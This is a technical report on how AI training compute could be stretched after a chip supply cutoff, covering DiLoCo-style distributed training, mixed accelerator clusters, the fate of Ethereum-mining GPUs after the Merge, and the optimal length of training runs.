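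Most of this work measures how well a model predicts text before the later training that turns it into an assistant. Acker, Becker and colleagues (2025), in *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?*, followed a model of about 550 million parameters through all of its training, with eight groups. After the final stage, the conventionally trained model answered 33 percent of questions correctly on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The DiLoCo model scored 25 percent, the score expected from guessing. Switching to ordinary training after the first stage did not help.

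Acker and colleagues suggest that the groups' internal representations drift apart in a way that later training cannot repair. But their DiLoCo model was unusually weak after the first stage, with a loss 0.15 to 0.20 above the ordinary model's. Charles and colleagues found a gap of only 0.045 with the same number of groups and a model of similar size. The two teams used different text and different optimisers, so the comparison is only rough, but poor settings could account for much of the damage. A developer planning a run across many sites would still have good reason to run a smaller trial first and test the finished assistant as well as the loss.

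### Training over the ordinary internet

The same methods let people train models by pooling computers in small data centres and homes, without dedicated cables. A typical home connection uploads about 60 megabits per second. At that speed, training a model like DeepSeek-V3 with ordinary data parallelism would take about 5,000 years, according to Epoch AI.

Low-communication training has cut the time needed to train smaller models across distant sites to weeks or months. Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1, which has 10 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens using 6 × 10^22 FLOP. Its contributors alternated between training separately for about 38 minutes and synchronising for 7. By the end of 2025, the largest pretraining runs of this kind had used between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 FLOP, around a thousandth of the estimate for Grok 4. INTELLECT-2, a reinforcement learning run, used more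 than 800 contributing machines to generate practice answers for a model with 32 billion parameters.

Epoch AI does not expect bandwidth to be the main obstacle to larger runs. Stronger compression could allow INTELLECT-1's network to train a model eight times as large, which would take about 64 times the compute. Overlapping data exchange with computation could add another factor of four. Together these would bring the run to about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Developers have other techniques still to try, though few have tested them in combination.

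Finding enough chips is harder. The largest active network in late 2025, Covenant AI's Templar, had about one three-hundredth of the training speed of a leading data centre. Training runs over the internet had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. If both rates continued, the internet runs would catch up around the middle of 2031.

Epoch AI doubts that the projects can keep growing for so long, based on two earlier networks. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, reached a peak speed that would allow a run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. The computers that maintain Bitcoin are worth about $30 billion, and the same money spent on AI hardware could support a run of about 3 × 10^27 FLOP. Those runs would be 50 to 5,000 times as large as the projects' current runs, a size they would reach in only 1.3 to 2.8 years at 20-fold annual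 growth. Epoch AI gives 3 to 6 years, which would fit slower growth. Either way, it expects the projects to remain behind the frontier for the rest of the decade.

A cutoff would weaken one part of this argument, because the frontier would eventually stop moving away. If the projects kept growing 20-fold a year, they would close a thousandfold gap to a fixed target in 2.3 years. But they depend on spare chips, which would become scarcer as rental prices rose. Splitting training across so many small groups would also make it much less efficient. Epoch AI estimates that 10,000 groups would need about six times as much compute as a single cluster to train an equally good model. Even a network on the scale of Bitcoin's would achieve the equivalent of only 5 × 10^26 FLOP, about the same as Grok 4's training compute and a fifteenth of what Colossus 2 could do in 100 days.

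## Combining accelerators of different ages and speeds

A training run that used most of the world's accelerators would have to combine several kinds, mainly Nvidia's Blackwells and Hoppers and Google's TPUs. These chips differ in speed, memory and software, and any of these differences can leave some chips idle until others finish.

### What changes between generations

The table compares five chips using their makers' specifications. Speed is the peak rate for 16-bit numbers, in trillions of operations per second. Energy per operation is rated power divided by that speed, in picojoules (trillionths of a joule), and is given only for the Nvidia chips.

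| Chip | Speed | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Formats below 16 bits | Energy per operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 312 | 80 | 2.0 | Integers only | 1.3 |
| Nvidia H100 | 989 | 80 | 3.4 | 8-bit floating point | 0.7 |
| Nvidia B200 | 2,500 | 186 | 8.0 | 8-bit and 4-bit floating point | 0.5 |
| Google TPU v5p | 459 | 95 | 2.8 | Integers only | – |
| Google TPU v6e | 918 | 32 | 1.6 | Integers only | – |

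A newer chip can be much faster at arithmetic than an older one but improve less, or even be worse, in memory capacity or bandwidth. The TPU v6e has twice the arithmetic speed of the older v5p but only a third of the memory. Nvidia's B200 has eight times the arithmetic speed of the A100 but only four times the memory bandwidth, so the A100 is less outdated for work that mostly reads from memory.

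How much an old chip contributes to a run also depends on the number format. An A100 counts as 0.32 H100e based on its speed with 8-bit integers, which training rarely uses. In a run that used 8-bit floating point on H100s and 16-bit numbers on A100s, each A100 would contribute only about 0.16 H100e.

### Why the slowest chip sets the pace

In ordinary data parallelism, no chip can start the next update until all of them have finished the current one. If N chips get equal amounts of work, they all advance at the speed of the slowest, and the share of their combined speed that the run uses is

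N × slowest speed / sum of all speeds.

Suppose a developer has 40,000 Blackwells, which supply 100,000 H100e, and adds 10,000 Hoppers. The combined cluster has a capacity of 110,000 H100e. But if the work is split equally among the chips, each Blackwell does only as much as a Hopper, and the cluster delivers 50,000 H100e, half of what the Blackwells supplied alone.

The remedy, as with sites of unequal speed, is to give each Blackwell five pieces of text for every two that a Hopper gets. In principle the cluster then delivers the full 110,000, but some loss remains in practice. If the Hoppers run 10 percent slower than the developer expected, everything slows by 10 percent. Layers also come in whole numbers, so a pipeline split by layers can't always match the chips' speeds exactly. If a Blackwell gets seven layers and a Hopper gets three, the Hopper takes 3 units of time and the Blackwell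 2.8, which wastes about 5 percent of their combined speed.

### Splitting one model across unlike chips

Memory can matter more than peak speed in deciding how much work to give a chip. In *H2*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a 100-billion-parameter model on 1,024 chips of four types, identified only by letter. Chip D has more than 1.5 times the peak speed of an A100 but only 32 GB of memory, while Chip B has a lower peak speed than an A100 but 64 GB of memory. In clusters containing only one type, each Chip D processed 99.5 tokens a second and each Chip B processed 143.7. Assuming six operations per parameter per token, Chip D achieved less than 13 percent of its peak speed. An estimate of the chip stock based on peak speed would badly overstate what such a chip adds to a training run.

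Tang and colleagues joined the four types of chip in a pipeline. Each stage contains only one type, so chips of different types never combine gradients and only pass on the outputs of their layers. The chips with the most memory run the early stages, which have to store more unfinished pieces of the batch. A search program uses measured times per layer to decide how many layers each type gets.

The mixed cluster outperformed single-type training by up to 16 percent, but three of the four single-type clusters had to repeat calculations or move data to ordinary processors to save memory. The mixed cluster could probably avoid some of that by giving chips with little memory less to store. The result therefore doesn't show that mixing chips is generally better than using one kind.

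Other systems do show a loss from mixing chips. In *HARP* (2025), a mixed cluster had 93 percent of the peak speed of a uniform cluster running Megatron, Nvidia's standard training software, but delivered 83 percent of its throughput. That is about 89 percent of what the mixed cluster's peak speed would suggest. Throughput also depends heavily on how the work is divided. *Zorse* (2025), another system for mixed clusters, reports 1.5 to 4 times the throughput of earlier ones, some of which left H100s underused because memory ran short.

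### Decoupled DiLoCo

Google researchers have tested a way to let groups of chips run at different speeds without dividing the work so precisely. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) modifies Streaming DiLoCo so that not every group has to take part in each exchange.

Each group, or *learner*, has its own copy of the model and trains without waiting for the others. A central synchroniser, the *syncer*, runs on ordinary processors and keeps the shared version. The researchers divide the model into 24 fragments, and the syncer merges one fragment at every step, so each fragment gets an update once every 24 steps. Four rules determine how a merge works:

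- **Quorum:** the syncer waits until at least K of the M learners have reported, then collects the fragment from them. In most experiments K was 1.
- **Grace window:** if there is time to spare, the syncer waits a little longer so that more learners can join. An exchange has two training steps to finish. With steps of 5 seconds, a quorum that takes 2 seconds to gather and a merge that takes 3, the spare time is 10 − 2 − 3 = 5 seconds, and the syncer may wait for part of that.
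- **Token weighting:** each learner's changes count in proportion to the tokens it has processed, multiplied by its tokens per step. A learner that takes half as many steps of the same size gets half the weight. One that has lost half its chips but takes as many steps gets a quarter.
- **Return:** the syncer sends the merged fragment to every learner, including those that missed the merge. A learner that has been away for a long time first copies the model from another learner.

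The main purpose is to limit the damage from interruptions. The researchers simulated clusters in which each chip is interrupted once a year, so a cluster of 2.4 million chips would have an interruption every 13 seconds. The table shows *goodput*, the share of the cluster's time spent on useful training. An "elastic" group can drop the failed chips and continue with the others after a pause of tens of seconds.

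| Arrangement | 150,000 chips | 600,000 chips | 1.2 million chips | 2.4 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One group, not elastic | 72% | 38% | 27% | 18% |
| One elastic group | 88% | 69% | 58% | 40% |
| 8 learners | 98% | 94% | 88% | 80% |
| 16 learners | 99% | 96% | 93% | 86% |

A cluster split into M equal learners has about the same goodput as a single elastic group with 1/M as many chips, because an interruption stops only the learner where it happens.

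One interruption per chip per year is a harsh assumption. The rate in Meta's Llama 3 log works out to about one every six chip-years. At that rate, 2.4 million chips would have as many interruptions as about 400,000 chips in the simulation, and a single elastic group would lose roughly a quarter of its time. The advantage of 16 learners would then be about 1.3-fold instead of 2.2-fold. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard 2026), Google's announcement of the method, compares the method's 88 percent goodput with 27 percent for conventional training. The 27 percent figure is for training without elasticity, and an elastic group reached 58 percent.

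These clusters were only simulated. The real experiments used on the order of a thousand chips, and the researchers imitated failures by shrinking the batches. This had little effect on the models' performance. A 5-billion-parameter model trained conventionally, without failures, averaged 70.1 percent on text benchmarks and 58.7 percent on vision benchmarks. With eight learners and the failures simulated for a cluster of 1.2 million chips, the averages were 69.8 and 58.6 percent. Results were similar for other models with up to 9 billion parameters.

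After later training, the models held up better than the one in the study by Acker and colleagues. They matched or beat the conventional model on mathematics, coding and multilingual questions. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, they scored about 18 percent, compared with 21 percent for the conventional model, so some loss in performance may remain.

### Mixed TPUs and larger differences in speed

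Google also tested the method on mixed hardware, with four learners on TPU v5p chips and four on another generation. That generation is the v5e in the paper's text but the v6e in its results table and in Google's announcement. The slowest learners were 18 percent slower than the fastest, and the researchers added another 10 percent of variation. They trained a 2-billion-parameter model on 26 billion tokens in three ways.

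| Rule for merging | Goodput | Text average | Vision average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for all eight learners | 84% | 54.4 | 37.6 |
| Quorum of one, no grace window | 100% | 51.4 | 25.7 |
| Quorum of one, with grace window | 100% | 55.3 | 37.0 |

With the grace window, the chips did 19 percent more useful work in the same time, and the model was about as good. Without it, the syncer often merged only one learner's work, and the model was clearly worse.

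The difference in speed was small compared with the 2.5-fold gap between a Hopper and a Blackwell. But a developer can make learners about equally fast by giving more chips to those that use Hoppers. A learner with 250,000 Hoppers is about as fast as one with 100,000 Blackwells, at least by the chips' specifications. Google's researchers similarly adjusted the number of TPUs per learner to allow for differences in memory.

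The same method could also use older chips that are free for only part of the day. In another experiment, the researchers started with four learners and sometimes added up to 12 more, keeping the total amount of training constant. Doubling the number of learners for half of the training cut the total time by 25 percent, exactly the reduction expected if learners could join and leave without delay. Conventional training was no faster with the same extra chips because the time spent adding them offset the gain.

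*HeLoCo*, a June 2026 paper by Al Asif, Diem and colleagues, tests much larger speed differences. Its system applies each group's update to a central model as soon as the update arrives, although a slow group may have started from a version that is many updates old. The method compares each block of weights in the update with the model's recent direction of movement. It leaves the block alone if the two agree, reduces the part that points the opposite way if they conflict, and turns the block slightly if they are nearly unrelated.

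The researchers used five workers, whose steps took between 1 and 15 seconds. The table compares HeLoCo's loss with that of ordinary synchronous DiLoCo, first after training on the same amount of text and then after training for the same time. Negative numbers mean HeLoCo did better.

| Seconds per step for the five workers | Same text | Same time |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 2, 2, 2 | −1.2% | −3.0% |
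| 1, 1, 1, 1, 2 | −0.2% | −10.8% |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 15 | +0.5% | −22.1% |
| 1, 15, 15, 15, 15 | +15.4% | +0.3% |

A twofold difference in speed, the closest tested to the gap between Hopper and Blackwell, did not harm training. The method failed when most of the workers were extremely slow, because their updates were too old to be useful. These results are weak evidence about frontier training, since the models had only 15 million parameters, less than a hundredth as many as the model in Google's mixed-hardware test.

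Sorting the stock by both site and chip type would also create more groups, which would increase DiLoCo's penalty for splitting up a run. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (Horoi, Thérien and colleagues, 2026) describes a different rule for combining updates that reduced this penalty in tests with up to 128 workers. The models in those tests were also small, with at most about a billion parameters.

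### Incompatible software

Chips from different makers need different software. Developers program Nvidia's chips through CUDA, Google's through the XLA compiler, Amazon's through Neuron and Huawei's through CANN. Many developers write models in PyTorch, a common layer above these systems, but Tang and colleagues found that the same PyTorch operation could behave differently on different chips. Some operations were missing on some chips, and others added numbers in a different order, which changed the rounding.

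To check that the differences were tolerable, Tang and colleagues trained a 20-billion-parameter model for 300 steps on each of their four chips and on an A100. The four chips' losses differed from the A100's by an average of 0.4 to 1.2 percent, within the team's limit of 1.5 percent. A frontier run has millions of steps, so a short test cannot rule out problems that build up slowly.

Moving data between chips is another obstacle, because each chipmaker's communication library usually connects only its own chips. Engineers can pass data through the servers' CPUs, but this is slow. Tang and colleagues wrote a library that sends data directly between unlike chips, which cut the average delay about tenfold compared with the usual method.

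With such a library, the remaining loss can be small. In experiments with models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, *Joint Training on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs* (2026) reached 94 and 98 percent of the throughput of Nvidia chips alone. This is weak evidence about chips of unequal speed, since the AMD chips alone were only 3 to 8 percent slower. In *HetCCL* (2026), a training step took 7.6 percent longer on one Nvidia server and one from another maker than on two Nvidia servers. Two servers of each kind should therefore have given 1.86 times the throughput of the two Nvidia servers, but they gave 1.56 times, or 84 percent of the expected throughput. Part of this loss would occur in any cluster that doubled in size while training such a small model.

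Decoupled DiLoCo could avoid most of the communication problem. Learners exchange only model weights, through ordinary processors, so a TPU never has to communicate directly with an Nvidia chip. Engineers would still have to write the training program for each kind of chip and make the results agree. Google's experiments used only TPUs, so they did not test combining them with Nvidia chips.

### Giving older chips different work

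In reinforcement learning, old and new chips can work together without splitting the work of each update. Older chips can generate the attempts at problems, which depends mostly on memory bandwidth, while newer chips update the model, which depends mostly on arithmetic speed.

Rental costs show why this can pay. Li, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *Reshaping Rollout Workloads for Asynchronous RL Post-Training on Heterogeneous Accelerators*, list three chips, including the H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market. Dividing their figures by the hourly cost gives:

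| Chip | Cost per hour | Trillion 16-bit operations per second, per dollar | Bandwidth (GB/s) per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| BI-V150 | $0.22 | 436 | 3,600 |
| A910X | $0.67 | 467 | 2,900 |
| H800 | $2.00 | 495 | 1,700 |

All three chips provide about the same arithmetic speed per dollar, but the cheapest provides twice as much bandwidth per dollar as the H800. Li and colleagues' scheduler keeps many short attempts on the cheaper chips and moves long ones to chips with more bandwidth. In groups of mixed chips, it generated up to 48 percent more tokens per second than the best existing method.

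The best chip also depends on the task. *RollArt* (2025) compares H800s with an equal-cost set of H20s, which compute more slowly but have fast memory. The H20s took 49 to 79 percent as long as the H800s when the work was mostly generating long answers, but the H800s took 53 percent as long as the H20s when it was mostly processing long inputs.

The chips can also be in different buildings. *StreamRL* (2025) reports a test in which 32 H20s in one data centre generated answers with a 7-billion-parameter model while H800s in another trained it. Throughput per dollar was 1.23 to 1.31 times as high as with one data centre. Even for a 72-billion-parameter model, sending the new weights over a dedicated link took less than 2 percent of the time.

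Dividing the work wastes time if one group of chips has to wait for the other. *RolloutPipe* (2026) points out that many systems leave the training chips idle until every attempt is complete. Developers can start training on finished attempts earlier, or have idle training chips help with generation. *Accelerating Disaggregated RL for Visual Generative LLMs with Diffusion-Based Parallelism* (2026) describes a system that takes the second approach. On eight GPUs of one kind and eight of another, it trained a video model 1.46 to 1.85 times as fast as a system in which all chips did each stage together.

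In a simple example, specialisation raises the output of a mixed fleet by 12.5 percent. By the specifications above, an A100 has an eighth of a B200's arithmetic speed and a quarter of its bandwidth. Suppose that each unit of reinforcement learning takes a B200 one hour of training and one hour of generation. If 100 B200s and 200 A100s all do both kinds of work, they complete about 67 units an hour. If the A100s only generate, and the B200s do all the training and the remaining generation, they complete 75.

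The gain would be much smaller with the chips that make up most of the stock. An H100 has about 40 percent of a B200's arithmetic speed and 42 percent of its bandwidth, so neither chip is much better suited to one role than to the other. Dividing the roles would still avoid running the chips in lock-step, but a developer could do this only for the reinforcement learning part of a run.

### How efficient a mixed run could be

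A reasonable estimate is that a mixed run would be 75 to 95 percent as efficient as the same chips in separate, well-run clusters of one kind. The upper end is close to the results for AMD and Nvidia chips of similar speed. The lower end assumes both the 11 percent loss that HARP had within a mixed cluster and the 16 percent loss that Google's TPUs had when all learners had to wait for the slowest (0.89 × 0.84 ≈ 0.75). The range excludes the separate penalty for training in many groups. It is also a long extrapolation, because none of the mixed-hardware tests used more than about a thousand chips.

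At the old trend, a loss of 5 to 25 percent equals about two weeks to two months of growth. A developer who could not combine chips from different makers could use only Blackwells and Hoppers, which run on the same software. On the 2025 figures, this would exclude 36 percent of the stock, equal to a little over three months of growth.

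## What became of Ethereum-mining GPUs after September 2022

Epoch AI's count of 20 million H100e covers only chips sold for AI. The world also has many graphics cards, which use the same kind of processor for games and other work. After a cutoff, their owners might try to sell computing power to AI developers. Owners of roughly 20 million cards were in a similar position in 2022, when the cryptocurrency Ethereum stopped using those cards on a single day.

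Ethereum used to rely on *proof of work*, in which computers called miners competed to guess a number that would let them add the next block of transactions to the ledger. The winner received new coins. Each guess required reading parts of a dataset several gigabytes in size, which graphics cards do quickly. On 15 September 2022, an upgrade called the Merge ended these mining rewards by switching Ethereum to *proof of stake*, in which people who deposit some of the currency confirm the transactions.

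### How many cards there were

Nobody registered the cards, but their number can be estimated by dividing the network's *hash rate*, its total guesses per second, by the speed of a typical card. The hash rate follows from how hard the puzzle was and how often someone solved it. *The PoW Landscape in the Aftermath of The Merge* (Kiffer, Skorik and colleagues, 2023) reports a hash rate of 874 trillion guesses per second a week before the Merge.

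McDonald (2021), in *Ethereum Emissions*, found that the median card in a large set of user benchmarks drew 109 watts while mining. He also estimated how many million guesses a second (MH/s) miners got per watt. Among cards that he could identify in one large mining pool, the average was 0.38, so

874 million MH/s / (109 W × 0.38 MH/s per W) ≈ 21 million cards.

McDonald's other efficiency estimates range from 0.34, for users of one mining program in late 2021, to 0.48, for newly benchmarked hardware at the time of the Merge. These imply 24 million and 17 million cards, respectively. Tom's Hardware's *Ethereum's Merge Completed Without a Hitch, GPUs Are Free* also estimated about 20 million, and calculated that 9.5 million would have been enough if every card had been a fast RTX 3080. Hashrate Index (2022) estimated $8 billion for all the mining hardware, which is a plausible $400 per card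 if there were 20 million cards.

The true number of cards could be somewhat lower, because some miners used purpose-built machines that each did the work of about nine cards. A much higher number is unlikely. Data Center Dynamics' *Ethereum Merge shifts cryptocurrency to proof-of-stake, essentially ending its GPU mining* cites the economist Alex de Vries's estimate that Ethereum used up to 72 terawatt-hours a year, two and a half times McDonald's peak estimate. For that to be right, the average card in 2022 would have had to be about as inefficient as the cards of 2015.

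### Why the cards were poor at training

Most mining cards had 6 to 12 gigabytes of memory. Training takes at least 12 bytes of memory per parameter, so an 8-gigabyte card can train a model of about half a billion parameters by itself. The 2-trillion-parameter model in the earlier example would need 3,000 such cards just to hold one copy, and they would have to exchange data constantly.

Mining rigs could not exchange data between cards quickly. According to McDonald's analysis, most of the hash rate came from rigs with about six cards each. Miners usually plugged each card into the host computer through an adapter with a single data lane, which carries at most about 1 gigabyte a second. An H100 can exchange 900 gigabytes a second with other GPUs over NVLink. The slow connection did not matter for mining, because each card kept the data it needed in its own memory and sent back only occasional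 results.

The links between rigs were slower still. Suppose an operator trains a half-billion-parameter model on rigs of six RTX 3070s, joined by ordinary 1-gigabit Ethernet. Each rig has to receive about 2 gigabytes of gradients per update, which takes 16 seconds. At 30 percent utilisation, the rig could have processed about 400,000 tokens in that time. The critical batch size for such a model is around 4 million tokens, by the formula of Bergsma and colleagues. Split among ten rigs, a batch of that size gives each rig only about 16 seconds of work per update, so the cards already spend half their time waiting. Those 60 cards have the peak speed of five H100s. Low-communication training would allow many more rigs but not a larger model, and DiLoCo, one such method, did not appear until 2023.

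Nvidia also sold cards made only for mining, with no display outputs and often with a slower connection to the host computer. The most powerful, the CMP 170HX, used the same silicon as the A100 but had only 8 gigabytes of memory, and Nvidia had throttled some of its arithmetic. McDonald estimated from Nvidia's reported sales of $526 million that the mining-only cards together made 28 trillion guesses a second, about 3 percent of the network's total.

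### The fleet in H100 equivalents

The RTX 3070 was the most common Nvidia card among users of that mining program, and the much older Radeon RX 580 was the most common AMD card. According to the manufacturers' specifications, an RTX 3070 can do 163 trillion 8-bit operations a second, or 0.08 H100e. The RX 580 has no fast mode for low-precision numbers and can do about 6 trillion operations a second, or 0.003 H100e.

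About 55 percent of the program's cards were from Nvidia. If all of those had been RTX 3070s and all the others RX 580s, a fleet of 20 million would have come to

(11 million × 0.08) + (9 million × 0.003) ≈ 0.9 million H100e.

Many of the Nvidia cards were older and slower than the 3070, so half a million H100e may be more accurate. Both figures exceed the 0.3 million H100e of Ampere data-centre chips in Epoch AI's count, which starts in 2022. On paper, miners had switched off a very large amount of computing power by the standards of the time.

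Almost none of this hardware could have been used in a frontier training run. The RX 580s lack the matrix units that speed up training, and the RTX 3070 trains at only 4 percent of an H100's speed when both use 16-bit numbers with full-precision sums. The memory and network limits also rule out large models. The rigs are better suited to running small models, since each rig can answer requests on its own. The speed of generating text depends mostly on memory bandwidth, and an RTX 3070 has 13 percent as much as an H100. Eleven million of them would have had the bandwidth of about 1.5 million H100s, though only for models that fit into 8 gigabytes.

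### Where the cards went

Many miners first switched to other currencies. Kiffer and colleagues tracked the hash rates of the 20 coins that gained most and converted them to Ethereum's units. On the day of the Merge, at least 41 percent of Ethereum's mining power moved to these coins, most of it to Ethereum Classic, an older offshoot that still used proof of work. But the coins paid out a roughly fixed amount, which miners now had to share among many more cards. Five months later, earnings per hash were about an eighth of what Ethereum had paid, and only 12 percent of the old mining power remained, equal to some 2.5 million cards.

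An executive at the mining company Luxor had predicted this quite accurately. In The Block's *What's left for Ethereum GPU miners after the Merge*, he estimated that other coins could support about 100 trillion guesses a second, which would leave around 90 percent of the network with no use in mining. On discussion forums, Kiffer and colleagues found some miners who carried on despite poor returns because they were betting that a coin would rise in price, and others who did so because they used the heat at home.

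Resale to gamers was an obvious choice for the rest, and it began before the Merge. The prices of the RTX 3070, 3080 and 3090 fell by about 60 percent in the year to August 2022, according to Hashrate Index. Falling cryptocurrency prices contributed to the drop, so it doesn't show precisely how many cards miners sold. PC Gamer's *Reasons to be cheerful* (2022) noted that the hash rate had dropped less than expected in the final days before the Merge, which means many other miners kept mining until the end.

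Some owners rented out their cards through online marketplaces. The cards suit film rendering because each one can work on a separate frame if the scene fits in its memory. The number of cards that went to rendering, small AI models or scrap is unknown. Hash rates show only that up to 88 percent of the fleet's computing power left mining, and they don't distinguish cards reused for gaming from cards thrown away.

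The electricity used to mine Ethereum is easier to trace than the GPUs. *The Power of Ethereum's Merge* (DSHR's Blog, 2022) argues that operators diverted most of it to mining Bitcoin, so total carbon emissions from cryptocurrencies fell by only about 35 percent. Bitcoin mining needs specialised machines, so operators who switched kept their sites and power supplies but replaced their GPUs.

### CoreWeave

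CoreWeave is the best-known company to have moved from mining to AI. It began mining Ethereum in the 2010s and at one point had the largest such operation in the United States, according to Runtime's *How CoreWeave went all in on Nvidia to take on Big Cloud*. TheEnergyMag's *Miner Weekly* (2026) calls surplus GPUs after the Merge a "launchpad" for CoreWeave's success and suggests that its move into AI might have been slower or smaller without the Merge.

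The company's accounts give the old cards a much smaller role. CoreWeave's *Prospectus*, published in March 2025 for its stock-market listing, dates the launch of its cloud service to 2020 and the end of its mining business to September 2022. The table covers the following years, with GPU counts and power figures that are minimums or approximations for the end of each year.

| Year | GPUs | Data centres | Power (MW) | Spending on property and equipment |
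|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 17,000 | 3 | 10 | $72 million |
| 2023 | 53,000 | 10 | 70 | $2.9 billion |
| 2024 | 250,000 | 32 | 360 | $8.7 billion |

Most of the GPUs at the end of 2024 were Hoppers, which amounts to at least 125,000 H100e. Even if all 17,000 GPUs from 2022 had been old mining cards as fast as an RTX 3070, they would have amounted to 1,400 H100e, about 1 percent as much. Power per GPU also more than doubled over the two years, from about 590 to 1,440 watts, as expected when a company fills its halls with data-centre chips.

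Mining did give CoreWeave experience and customers. Runtime reports that while CoreWeave was still a miner, companies that could not afford the large cloud providers' prices approached it for access to GPUs. It then rendered visual effects and ran AI models before ChatGPT set off the rush for training hardware, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia-backed AI cloud provider increases use of cryptocurrency mining facilities*. CoreWeave's three founders still led the company when it went public.

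CoreWeave also reused mining sites owned by Core Scientific, a Bitcoin miner. In June 2024 it signed a 12-year contract for 200 megawatts at Core Scientific's data centres. By February 2025 the total had grown to about 590 megawatts at six sites, according to The Block's *CoreWeave previously mined Ethereum* (2025). Mining sites need conversion because AI clusters use fast networks and often liquid cooling, but they already have the grid connection that a new data centre might wait years for.

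### HIVE and Hut 8

The Canadian company HIVE tried harder to reuse its cards. *HIVE's Evolution Continues with GPU Cloud Venture* (Sharp), the company's own newsletter, describes plans to move 38,000 Nvidia GPUs from mining to a cloud service. HIVE's chief executive hoped the service would bring in $100 million a year, or about $2,600 per card. The trial service was then earning a little over $1 million a year, according to Blockworks' *Crypto miner Hive CEO anticipates $100M annual revenue from GPU computing*.

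Three years later HIVE was expanding its AI business with chips it had bought new. By August 2026 it had 5,500 GPUs in service, earning about $35 million a year, and a three-year, $225 million contract for 2,304 of Nvidia's GB200s, according to Pulse 2.0's *HIVE Digital Technologies Reveals $110 Million Of Active And Contracted GPU Cloud*. The contract works out to about $33,000 per chip each year, more than twelve times what HIVE had once hoped to earn from a mining card. At 2.5 H100e each, the 2,304 chips have nearly twice the peak speed of 38,000 RTX 3070s.

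HIVE's sites have kept their value better. The company bought a site in New Brunswick to mine Bitcoin and expanded it to 70 megawatts. HIVE Digital Technologies' *HIVE Achieves FY2026 Total Revenue* lists a site of that size in the province among those the company plans to use for AI. HIVE can also use new power capacity for either Bitcoin or AI, depending on which pays more.

Hut 8, another Canadian miner, spent $30 million on GPUs in 2021. McDonald estimates that this bought 20,000 to 60,000 cards, at most 0.3 percent of the world's mining fleet. After the Merge, Hut 8 announced that, like HIVE, it would add Bitcoin machines and move its GPUs to AI and scientific computing. Both companies reported large losses in the period that Kiffer and colleagues studied.

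### What would be different after a cutoff

Owners in 2022 had little reason to adapt old mining cards for AI when they could buy better ones. An RTX 3070 is rated at 220 watts, or about 2,700 watts per H100-equivalent, compared with 700 for an H100. A company with a fixed power supply could therefore get almost four times the computing power by replacing its cards, along with enough memory and bandwidth for work that customers would pay for. After a cutoff, it would have no replacements to buy, and scarcity would raise rental prices for the cards that still worked. The low reuse of mining cards for AI therefore probably understates how much owners would reuse old cards after a cutoff.

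The Merge also came eleven weeks before ChatGPT, when few people wanted to run a language model on their own hardware. Developers have since released many small open models and learned to store each parameter in 4 bits, so a 7-billion-parameter model takes up 3.5 gigabytes instead of 14 and fits on an 8-gigabyte card. After a cutoff, old cards could handle some simple requests, which would free data-centre chips for training.

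The whole Ethereum-mining fleet, at 0.9 million H100 equivalents, would add only about 2 percent to the stock of AI chips in late 2026. Even if every card could join a training run at full speed, the gain would equal five days of growth at the trend before the cutoff. Gamers own more cards than miners did. Kiffer and colleagues cite an estimate that Ethereum miners bought at least 10 percent of the GPUs produced between October 2020 and March 2022, so up to nine times as many went elsewhere. But most of those are in homes, one to a computer, so they would be even harder to join together than mining rigs.

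The accelerators that now run recommender systems or serve chatbots would be easier to move to training than Ethereum-mining GPUs were in 2022. They already have the memory and fast links that mining cards lacked, so the remaining obstacles are mostly contracts and software. The mining companies' sites, however, were valuable because new chips were available to fill them. If deliveries stopped, a former mine with 70 megawatts to spare could house accelerators from crowded data centres, but it would not increase the world's supply of chips.

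## Running the same chips for longer

A developer can raise training compute without more chips by making the run longer. In the formula C = S × s × p × u × t, tripling the duration t triples the compute. The largest runs with known durations took about three months. In normal times, the length worth running is limited because a run that starts early uses chips and methods that are out of date by the time it ends. A cutoff would remove the part of this limit that comes from newer chips.

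### Whether to start or wait

In 1999 Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, worked out when an astronomer with a fixed budget should delay buying a computer. They assumed that the computing power available at a given price doubles every 18 months. At that rate, a calculation that would take 41.2 months on a computer bought today would finish 3.25 months sooner if the astronomer waited a year to buy a faster one. A calculation that would take less than about 26 months on a computer bought today should start at once.

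Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, applied similar reasoning to AI. Suppose a developer has to finish a run by date T and begins on date S (in this derivation the start date, not the chip stock). It keeps the same chips and algorithms throughout, and the ones available at the start improve at a continuous rate g. The useful computation it gets for its money is proportional to

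(T − S) × e^(gS).

The first factor shrinks as the developer waits, while the second grows. The derivative with respect to S is

e^(gS) × [g × (T − S) − 1],

which is zero when T − S = 1/g. The best length therefore depends only on the rate of progress. With g = 0.82 and two years left, for example, waiting a month costs 4 percent of the remaining time but makes each remaining month worth 7 percent more, so waiting pays. With six months left, another month's delay costs 17 percent and the developer should already have started.

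### The limit with and without better chips

In 2022 Sevilla and colleagues assumed that hardware performance per dollar doubles about every two and a half years, a rate of 0.28 a year. They used a rate of 0.54 for algorithms, or about 1.7-fold a year, based on a 44-fold gain over seven years that mostly predate large language models. Epoch AI later updated the rates to 1.35-fold a year for hardware and threefold for algorithms, which gives a best training run length of 8.6 months, with a 90 percent interval of 6.1 to 14.2. The table adds the faster hardware progress that Epoch AI has measured since 2023 and the cases after a cutoff.

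| What improves while the developer waits | Combined rate g | Best length |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware (2022 estimate) | 0.28 | 43 months |
| Hardware, and algorithms at 1.7-fold a year | 0.82 | 15 months |
| Hardware at 1.35-fold, algorithms at threefold | 1.40 | 9 months |
| Hardware at 1.49-fold, algorithms at threefold | 1.50 | 8 months |
| Algorithms only, at threefold | 1.10 | 11 months |
| Algorithms only, at 1.7-fold | 0.54 | 22 months |
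| Nothing | 0 | No limit |

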